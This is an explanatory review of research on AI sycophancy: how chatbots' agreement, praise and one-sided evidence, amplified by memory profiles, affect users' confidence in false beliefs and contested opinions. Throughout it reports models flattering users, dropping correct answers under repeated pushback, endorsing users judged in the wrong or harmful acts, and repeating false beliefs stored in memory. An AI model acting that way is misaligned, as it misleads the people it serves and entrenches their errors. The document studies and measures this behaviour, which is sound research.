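# How personalized affirmation from AI shifts users' confidence in false beliefs

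## What is personalized affirmation, and how is confidence in a belief measured?

Personalized affirmation means that an AI assistant tells a user they are right and tailors the message to them. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Researchers have known since about 2022 that these models tend to side with the user. Most experiments on how this affects users, including whether it makes them more confident in false beliefs, date from 2025 and 2026.

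In an invented example of personalized affirmation, a user tells an AI assistant that the Great Wall of China is the only human structure visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The assistant replies: "Yes, exactly. You have a real eye for scale. The wall runs for more than 20,000 kilometres, and astronauts have photographed it from orbit." The user's belief is false. The wall is only a few metres wide, and the Moon is roughly a thousand times farther away than the astronauts were when they photographed it.

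### Agreement, praise and one-sided evidence

"Yes, exactly" is agreement, because the assistant adopts the user's claim. "You have a real eye for scale" is praise, whether or not the claim is true. Both facts in the last sentence are correct, but the assistant picked them because they support the user, and it left out the wall's width and the Moon's distance. Facts or arguments selected this way are *one-sided evidence*, whether they are true or false.

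*Affirmation* is any reply that tells users they are right, whether through agreement, praise or supporting evidence. *Sycophancy*, a narrower term, is an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or favour the user's view beyond what the evidence warrants. If the user had written only that the wall is very long, "Yes, exactly" would have been affirmation but not sycophancy.

Measuring sycophantic agreement on a factual matter requires knowing whether the user was right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classifies replies on that basis. Echoing a user's wrong answer counts as sycophantic agreement, endorsing a right one counts as genuine agreement, and praise is labeled separately, whether or not the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim for validity, so that a grader can tell warranted agreement from a failure to correct.

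An assistant can praise a user without agreeing with them, for example by calling a question brilliant and then answering no. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts a position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. People also notice the difference. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people rate chatbots on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The ratings fell into three clusters (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that correlated only weakly to moderately with one another.

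Researchers use the word "sycophancy" in different ways. Rehani and colleagues note that dictionaries tie it to insincerity and personal gain, which are hard to establish for a language model. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat it as biased selection of the evidence a user sees, and contrast it with hallucination, where a model introduces falsehoods. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, group agreement and flattery as "agreement sycophancy" and use "perspective sycophancy" for replies that mirror the user's viewpoint, sometimes without openly endorsing anything. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that such differences limit comparison across studies.

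It therefore helps to check what a "sycophantic" assistant did in a given experiment. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, separately tested chatbots that supplied facts and chatbots that only offered validation. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a language model to check every transcript against a list of 201 considerations for and against the choices. The model then rated agreement and flattery on separate nine-point scales.

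### How much the assistant knows about the user

Personalization means shaping a reply to the individual, and it comes in degrees. The lightest form requires only the view the user has just stated. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the suggested opening message described a decision and which way the participant was leaning, and the chatbot based its first reply on that.

An assistant can also draw on the conversation so far. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 students at US colleges, about 90 queries each, and gave models a student's whole history together with a new question. An assistant can also store a memory profile, which is a summary of the user that it consults in later conversations. To build these profiles, Jain and colleagues had a model read each history in chunks of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and summarize what it found.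 A separate prompt then told the answering model to personalize its reply. For comparison, they asked the same questions with no history, and again after unrelated conversations of matching length. With a profile, the assistant in the Great Wall exchange might have changed its compliment to "As an architect, you have a real eye for scale."

Most experiments on people's confidence use only light personalization. Batista and Griffiths gave participants three rounds with a chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann allowed at most four minutes per decision. Jain and colleagues used much more personal history, but they studied the assistants' replies and did not test whether the replies made anyone more confident in a belief. A large effect of memory on what assistants write is therefore not direct evidence of a large effect on what users think.

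### Certainty, extremity and calibration

A belief is a claim that a person takes to be true. Certainty, or confidence, is how sure the person is of it, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it. Batista and Griffiths had people guess a hidden rule and rate each guess from 0 ("Certainly Incorrect") to 100 ("Certainly Correct"). They then subtracted the first rating from the last to get the change in confidence. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Conlon and Schwardmann asked a more specific question. For instance, participants who had decided how much money to send to a stranger rated how certain they were that their best decision lay within ten cents of that amount.

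Questions about opinions can also mix two kinds of certainty. *Clarity* is the sense of knowing one's own attitude, and *correctness* is the sense that the attitude is valid. *Values and attitude certainty* reports earlier findings that stating an attitude repeatedly raises clarity but not correctness, while evidence that other people agree affects correctness more than clarity. An assistant's "you're right" seems closer to agreement from other people, though a chat also gives users several chances to restate their view. Many studies use measures that cannot separate the two kinds of certainty. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, for example, combines four clarity questions and three correctness questions into a single index.

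An attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad, and *attitude extremity* is its distance from the neutral midpoint of the scale. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* describes the usual way to score it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, answers of 5 and 7 are both favourable, but 7 is three points from neutral and 5 is only one. Extremity is different from certainty. A person can support a policy at 7 while admitting they have read little about it, and another can be at 4 with complete conviction. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, describe the correlations between such features of an attitude as modest, so a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

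Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy across many answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) call people well calibrated if, over the long run, the answers they give a particular probability are correct in that proportion. Their participants chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and wrote down a probability from 0.5 to 1 that their choice was right. The researchers then grouped the answers by stated probability and plotted the share correct in each group. In such studies, people are typically right about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

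Two numbers summarize the mismatch. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the proportion correct. The calibration score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} n_t\,(r_t - c_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_t$ is the number in group $t$, $r_t$ is the stated probability and $c_t$ is the share correct. A perfect score is zero. Squaring removes the sign, so only the overconfidence figure shows whether people are overconfident or underconfident.

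Whether a rise in confidence is harmful depends on what happens to accuracy. Suppose someone answers ten questions with an average confidence of 80% and gets six right. Their overconfidence is 20 percentage points, the gap between 80% confidence and 60% accuracy. If an affirming assistant raises their average confidence to 90% and they still get six right, the gap grows to 30 points. If the assistant also gives them information that raises their score to nine, the gap disappears.

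### The standard deviation as a common unit

A 10-point effect on a 100-point scale is hard to compare directly with a half-point effect on a five-point scale, so researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. A 10-point effect is 0.5 SD if ratings typically lie about 20 points from the average, but 1 SD if they typically lie about 10 points from it.

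In Batista and Griffiths's study, for example, changes in certainty differed by 30.1 points between participants who saw confirming number sequences and those who saw disconfirming ones. The standard deviation of those changes, pooled over the two groups, was about 29 points, which gives an effect of 1.04 SD. Using the standard deviation of the ratings themselves would give a different result, because ratings and changes in ratings can vary by quite different amounts.

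### False beliefs and contested opinions

The belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is factually wrong. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed three statements, including one that governments should ban single-use plastics. Neither supporters nor opponents of that ban are wrong in the same sense, because their opinions depend partly on how they weigh convenience, cost and the environment. If an affirming assistant moves a supporter from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale, the supporter's attitude has become more extreme, but this doesn't by itself show that the supporter has moved away from the truth.

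Contested opinions rest on factual beliefs that can be false, such as how much plastic waste a ban would prevent. If an assistant makes people more certain by giving them one-sided evidence, the added certainty can also be unwarranted. Studies that record only support for a policy and certainty about that support don't measure whether the underlying beliefs are false or the added certainty is unwarranted. They show that affirmation can change people's support or certainty, which is relevant to false beliefs but doesn't directly test its effect on them.

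Tests of false belief need tasks with a known answer, such as general-knowledge questions, calculations or hidden rules. Conlon and Schwardmann class seven of their 30 tasks as objective, including calculations such as estimating a tax bill and updating a probability after new information. Batista and Griffiths showed participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. A participant who guessed "increases by 2" held a false belief, and an assistant could support it with 8-10-12, which also fits the true rule. The task thus isolates one-sided evidence that contains no falsehood, but it is abstract and has little at stake.

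Personal conflicts fall somewhere in between. Jain and colleagues took their advice scenarios from a Reddit forum, choosing posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Researchers can score replies against that verdict, but it is the consensus of strangers who heard only one side of the story.

### Compared with what?

The size of an "effect of affirmation" also depends on the comparison group. Suppose an experimenter recruits people who are all 60% certain that the Great Wall claim is true and randomly assigns them to four groups. One group talks to an *affirming assistant*, which is told to validate the user. Another talks to a *default assistant*, which has no instructions that make it more or less agreeable. A third talks to a *challenging assistant*, which is told to question or contradict the user. The fourth, the *no-chat control*, answers the same questions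 without talking to an AI. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes a spread of 20 points.

| Group | Certainty at the end | Affirming group's lead | Lead in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming assistant | 70 | – | – |
| Default assistant | 66 | 4 points | 0.2 |
| No chat | 64 | 6 points | 0.3 |
| Challenging assistant | 55 | 15 points | 0.75 |

All three leads are correct, but they measure different effects. The instruction to validate adds 4 points to the effect of an ordinary assistant, a figure that leaves out whatever affirmation the ordinary assistant already gives. Talking to the affirming assistant rather than to none adds 6 points. The 15-point lead compares two specially instructed assistants, and 9 of those points exist because the challenging assistant left people less certain than they would have been on their own. Reporting 15 points as the harm done by affirmation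 would more than double the harm. To see whether ordinary assistants entrench people, readers should compare the ordinary assistant group, at 66, with the group that talked to no assistant, at 64.

The affirming group's own rise, from 60 to 70, is also a poor measure, because the no-chat group rose by four points without talking to an assistant. Such a rise is plausible because an experiment that asks for the same rating twice gives people time to think about the issue and has them repeat their view. Tormala and Rucker list findings that either can make attitudes more extreme. Naveed and Fain found that confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale across all their participants. They had all talked to an assistant, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of thinking about the topic and answering again.

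Some experimenters have the control group chat with an AI about an unrelated subject. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which the control group talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats while the other participants discussed gun control. This design controls for the experience of chatting with an AI but not for time spent thinking about gun control, so part of any difference between the groups could come from thinking about the topic alone.

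## How often do AI assistants affirm false claims, and does knowing the user make it worse?

In everyday use, no experimenter tells a model to validate the user. Tests without that instruction have found affirmation rates from 0.08% to 100%. The tests differ in what the user said, how hard the user pushed, what the testers counted as affirmation and what the model knew about the user.

### How training can reward agreement

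After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which reply people would pick. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If people pick the more agreeable reply slightly more often, agreement earns slightly higher scores, and over many rounds the model can become far more agreeable than any rater wanted.

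In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model was overly flattering and agreeable. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. In a fuller account in May, it said a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

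That episode shows that user feedback can push a model towards agreement, but not that people generally prefer agreeable replies. A team at Meta tested whether they do in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three public collections of human choices between replies. A language model graded how far each reply sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a collection from Anthropic, paid workers asked to choose the more helpful reply picked the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

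Some of this preference was reasonable, since raters in the first two collections favoured the more agreeable reply by about 14 points when the user's factual claim was valid. The results differed most for invalid claims on moral and interpersonal matters. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, Anthropic's workers by 3.4, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. How much raters reward sycophancy therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they think their job is. The Meta team examined the ratings without training a model on them, but they warn that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

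Developers also replace human raters with language models that follow written criteria. The Meta team had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it. Those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under criteria that emphasized each of 20 values and criteria that emphasized each value's opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of *inappropriate agreement* was 39.9% under the criteria for the values and 36.9% under those for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement meant failing to challenge a claim that called for correction.

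The difference had been only 0.3 points after ten steps, so training widened it, but it is small compared with the 37.9% that the same model reached under neutral criteria. The team also chose those 20 values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

### Why measured rates differ so much

Models seldom affirm a statement that is plainly false and widely discussed. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that every model tested consistently rejected eleven common myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a larger test by Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and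 repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation, which gave 5,000 replies per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed a falsehood in four replies (0.08%). ChatGPT 3.5 did so in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and the other four models in less than 1.5%.

ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition, a rise that its average doesn't show. Obscure statements also accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors. But all seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the test merely repeated the statements, without adding any reason for an answer to change.

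To apply more pressure, Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different answer. They ran the model as a default assistant and with three sets of instructions that made it more or less agreeable. They also tested it on exam questions in which the user expressed no view. In another test, they described 1,591 personal conflicts twice, once from each person's side, and counted how often the model told both people they were not at fault.

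| Instructions to the model | Correct on neutral exam questions | Correct after repeated pressure | Sided with both people in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None (default assistant) | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Be supportive, disagree very gently | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Agree, even against the facts | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions barely changed how well the model answered when nobody pushed back, but they greatly changed how often it kept its answers when a user argued. The default assistant ended with 59.6% of its answers correct, 22 points below the version told to put accuracy first. Some of its wrong answers may have been wrong from the start, so it didn't necessarily give in on all of the remaining 40%. Still, an ordinary assistant can abandon a right answer when a user persists.

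Agreement rates rise again when no answer is provably right. On three sets of questions about philosophy, politics and language research, each with two possible answers, Naveed and Fain's default assistant chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. An assistant that ignored the user's view would match it about 50% of the time. They also asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without saying "I really like" the piece. When the two sets of feedback differed in tone, the default assistant was more positive after the remark 94.7% of the time.

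The most widely quoted figure comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared 11 models with human advisers and reported that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often". This is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On 3,027 requests for advice, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, while the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher. A 49% relative increase would have given only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

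The number is so high partly because of how it was measured. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly endorsed the action or explicitly declined to. Only 885 of the median model's 3,027 replies did either, so explicit endorsements probably made up about a quarter of a typical model's replies. The number also depends on the human replies used for comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that these came from top-voted Reddit answers and professional columnists, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

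Many of the actions in those requests may also have deserved endorsement. The models' endorsements in Cheng and colleagues' other two tests are harder to justify. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. The other test used statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. These are failures of moral judgment, so they don't show that a model would also affirm a user's false factual claim, such as that fungi are plants.

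Models vary widely even on a single test. The Meta team sent 14 models from five companies 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. With no information about the user, the most resistant model agreed inappropriately 0.18% of the time and the least resistant 47.9%. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when it signalled a lot. People who are least willing to reconsider a false belief may therefore get the most support for it.

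### What a profile of the user changes

Many commercial assistants appear to store short text notes about the user and place them before each new conversation. The model then receives a note such as "the user is a vegetarian" together with whatever the user asks next.

Jain and colleagues used their 38 students' chats to test how such information changes personal advice. They presented ten Reddit conflicts in which the user was at fault, and counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The second column below gives the rate of sycophantic replies with no background. The other columns give the change, in percentage points, when the model had unrelated conversations, the student's real chats or a memory profile.

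| Model | No background | Unrelated chats | Student's chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no significant change | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not reported as significant | no significant change | no significant change |

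The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in roughly 75% of replies, up from 30%. The profile had a much larger effect than the chats it summarized, which suggests that knowledge of the user was not the main cause. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, mattered more than the profile's content. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

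Understanding the user did matter for political explanations. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's explanation of a policy matched their own politics. Access to their chats raised the ratings only when the model could infer their political views from the chats. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model guessed those views very accurately than when it made no guess. So a student could get a one-sided explanation without ever having stated a view on the policy.

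The Meta team found a smaller but more consistent effect with invented users. A one-paragraph profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across the 14 models. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person changed little, so the match between the profile and the message seems to matter. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the average increase over no personalization fell to 2.4 points.

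These results are compatible with Jain and colleagues' much larger ones because the two teams tested different situations. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize and asked about ten conflicts in which the user was at fault. The Meta team covered factual claims, moral views and users' opinions of themselves and their work. Neither average is a reliable guide for factual claims alone.

### When the stored memory is itself a false belief

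A profile can also contain the mistake that a later question is about. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models by placing misleading memories before factual questions. In their example, a user asks neutrally whether the Great Wall is visible from space, and the assistant's memory includes a note that the user learned at school that it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed the most. Its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

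*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions containing factual errors related to a user's profile and scored their responses from 0 (complete deference) to 100 (complete resistance). GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with any of four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The paper's headline result, a drop of 26% to 61%, also covers irrelevant personal remarks and repetitive replies, so the scores for factual errors are better evidence for this question.

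*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. Across 18 models, the median model failed on 97% of 200 questions where a stored belief could bias the answer. Three models failed on all of them, and GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59%. Pulipaka and colleagues think these questions approximate the risk in real use, but their method gives reason to doubt this. They used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also worked on other models. They also generated three replies to each question and counted a failure if even one was bad. Under that rule, a model that gave a bad reply one time in three, at random, would fail about 70% of the questions. The benchmark shows that nearly all models have this weakness, but not how often users encounter it.

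*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why memory would do more harm than the original conversation. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a question that the misconception would lead it to get wrong. In one condition the model could read the whole earlier conversation, and in others it saw only what a commercial memory system had extracted. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the user's wrong answer.

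On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% of the time with the three memory systems. On moral questions with a strong consensus, it switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% with the memory system Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the same moral questions rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The gap between science and morals fits the results of tests without memory, where models hold to well-established facts much better than to judgments about conduct.

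Bensal and colleagues trace most of the damage to the extraction step, where Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to an average of 1.3 notes, about 47 tokens in total. Such notes tend to keep what the user believed and omit the assistant's reply. When the simulated assistant had criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, the switching rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which seems to retain more of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user had conceded the point, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%.

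An assistant can correct a user and later support the same mistake, because its memory stored the mistake but not the correction. This is most likely with users who were not persuaded the first time. The same effect helps when the user is right. With the user's correct belief stored in memory, models fixed 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong, and around 40% of the science questions.

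## How much does an affirming assistant raise certainty in controlled experiments?

Affirmation rates describe what assistants write but don't measure what users end up believing. Experiments that measured people's certainty after a short chat found differences between groups ranging from undetectable to more than one standard deviation. The largest differences came from comparisons with an assistant that contradicted people. Most participants discussed a political opinion or a personal conflict, and far fewer took part in tests where researchers could show that a belief was false.

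### A number puzzle with a known answer

In Batista and Griffiths's hidden-rule puzzle, 557 people recruited online worked with GPT-5.1-Chat. After guessing the rule behind 2-4-6, they saw two more sequences from the model, and made and rated a new guess after each. A typical participant finished the study in about five minutes.

The five groups of participants differed in how the model responded to a guess. One version showed sequences that fit the guess, and another showed sequences that broke it. A third used a fixed list of random even numbers regardless of the guess. All of these sequences fit the true rule, so none of the three versions gave false information. The fourth was the default assistant. The fifth, called "Agreeable" in the paper, was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions about which sequences to show.

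| Version of the assistant | Average change in confidence | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming examples | +9.5 points | 8.4% |
| Default assistant | +5.4 points | 5.9% |
| "Agreeable" | at most +9.5 points | 11.8% |
| Disconfirming examples | −20.6 points | 14.1% |
| Random examples | −56.8 points | 29.5% |

The paper shows the Agreeable group's change in confidence only on a chart. The text gives a range of −56.8 to +9.5 for the five groups' average changes, so enthusiastic validation raised confidence no more than confirming examples did. The Agreeable group also found the rule about twice as often as the default group, so the praise doesn't seem to have made people worse at the puzzle.

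Most participants in every group ended with a wrong rule, so the experiment tests confidence in false beliefs. Among those who never found the rule, Batista and Griffiths found that confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. The 26.3-point gap is 1.02 standard deviations, but 60% of it comes from the fall in the disconfirming group. No group rated its guesses again without seeing new sequences, so some of the 10.5-point rise may have come from spending longer on the puzzle.

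The fall of 56.8 points in the random group mostly reflects people responding sensibly to evidence. A random even sequence almost always rules out "increases by 2", so anyone with that guess had to drop it, and their last rating would have been for a different rule from their first. An average fall of 56.8 points also means that the group started at 56.8 or higher. If the other groups started at about the same level, as random assignment makes likely, the scale left their confidence room to rise by at most about 43 points, less than the random group's fall.

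The random group also had a higher dropout rate, with 16.1% leaving without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. This weakens the comparison, because those who left may have differed from those who stayed. They may have been the most discouraged, in which case the true fall in confidence was even larger, or they may still have been sure of their first guess and seen no point in continuing. Neither possibility would change the overall result, because even if everyone who left the random group had ended as confident as they began, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

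Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant inflated confidence about as much as the confirming one. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because their statistical test treated any difference smaller than 11.3 points as equivalent, and neither group's confidence rose by that much in total. The default group's rise of 5.4 points was statistically distinguishable from zero but small, at 0.24 SD.

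The results for finding the rule are also mixed. People shown random examples found it clearly more often than people using the default assistant, by 23.6 percentage points. People shown disconfirming examples were much less confident in wrong guesses than people shown confirming ones, but were not significantly more likely to find the rule.

### Political opinions

The largest set of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, involved 3,285 people. According to Hedrih, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o in the first experiment. Three groups discussed gun control with an affirming, a challenging or a default assistant, and a control group chatted about dogs and cats. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people and GPT-5, but the topics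 were abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the affirming assistant raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68. The challenging assistant lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Iyer gives no figure for its effect on certainty, but according to the paper's abstract, challenging chatbots also lowered certainty.

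A rise of 4 points is small, about 0.13 to 0.2 standard deviations if certainty ratings typically fell 20 to 30 points from the average. Part of it could come from thinking about gun control, because the control group chatted about pets. There is some evidence against that explanation, though it concerns extremity rather than certainty. People who discussed gun control with the default assistant did not become significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted they would.

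The third experiment tested which part of affirmation matters. It had 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and left out the default assistant. The affirming and challenging assistants each had two versions, one that supplied facts and one that only validated or disagreed. People became more extreme with the affirming assistant than with the challenging one, but only when the assistants supplied facts. According to the abstract, one-sided facts also drove the effect on certainty, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable.

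This agrees with the number puzzle, where confirming examples raised confidence at least as much as enthusiastic validation did. But the third experiment compared affirming assistants with challenging ones. Two assistants that supply no facts could both make people more certain, for instance by getting them to restate their views, and comparing the two would not reveal this. The result shows that facts explain the difference between the two assistants, but it doesn't show that validation has no effect.

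These experiments measured certainty in contested opinions, but one other result concerns something closer to a factual belief. After talking to an affirming assistant, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about politics is very unlikely to have made them more intelligent, so at least the increase in self-rated intelligence was unwarranted.

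Naveed and Fain found that more affirming assistants did not raise certainty significantly more than less affirming ones. They had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, with instructions ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing even against the facts. Discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. Confidence rose by 0.38 points overall on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions.

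A five-point scale spans four points, so 0.38 is equivalent to nearly 10 points out of 100, more than twice the 4-point effect on political certainty. But the average includes people who talked to the accuracy-first assistant, so it does not measure the effect of affirmation.

The two studies' results may be compatible. With about 50 people per assistant, Naveed and Fain could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, several times the likely size of the effect on political certainty. In separate tests, their default assistant already agreed with users' stated views most of the time, so the instructions to agree may have added little.

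Naveed and Fain did find signs of a difference when they counted how often confidence fell:

| Version of the assistant | Discussions in which confidence fell | Discussions in which the opinion became more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Default assistant | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| Supportive, disagree very gently | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Agree, even against the facts | 9.7% | 26.4% |

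After statistical adjustment, the odds of a fall in confidence were about five times higher with the accuracy-first assistant than with the default one. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6), and the overall test across the four assistants narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The assistant told to agree even against the facts produced more falls than the default assistant, though it should have produced the fewest if more agreement protected confidence. With about 150 discussions per assistant, this could be chance, or some people may have become suspicious when an assistant agreed with everything.

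Another experiment suggests that contradiction changes opinions more than affirmation does. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, opposed them or gave a balanced view. Opinions changed for 33% of people with the reinforcing chatbot, 31% with the balanced one and 59% with the opposing one. These figures would not include people who kept their opinion but became more certain of it.

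### Being in the right in a personal conflict

Cheng and colleagues found much larger differences in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions, then rated how far they were "in the right" on a seven-point scale. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an affirming or a disapproving assistant. The affirming assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

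| Experiment | People | Gap in "being in the right" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | 2.07 points | 1.75 to 2.39 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a human or an AI | 801 | 1.55 points | 1.21 to 1.88 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 points | 0.81 to 1.26 |

The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.6 or 1.7 points, so the gap was roughly 0.6 SD in the live chat and 0.9 to 1.3 SD for the imagined conflicts. Neither the warmth of the reply nor its apparent source significantly changed how right people thought they were.

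These gaps do not show how much affirmation raised anyone's rating, because every participant received either endorsement or disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The averages can be roughly reconstructed from the published percentages. People who received endorsement averaged between 5.1 and 5.3 in all three experiments. Those who received disapproval averaged about 3.3 and 3.6 for the imagined conflicts and 4.2 for the real ones. So nearly all the variation between the experiments came from the disapproval groups.

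One plausible reason is that people defend their own conduct more firmly than that of a character they are asked to imagine. Someone recalling a real argument also remembers details they didn't give the assistant, so they can dismiss its criticism as uninformed more easily than someone who has only read a short description. If so, the imagined conflicts exaggerate how far a single reply can change people's views of their own behaviour.

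The rating is also closer to a position on a scale of blame than to a measure of certainty, much as support for gun control is a position on a political scale. Someone can choose 6 because they believe they were mostly in the right, yet doubt that judgment.

Whether the belief was false depends on the experiment. For the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so endorsement moved participants away from that consensus. Nobody outside the real conflicts had judged them, and some participants may well have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues explain in the earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations so that people's views could shift.

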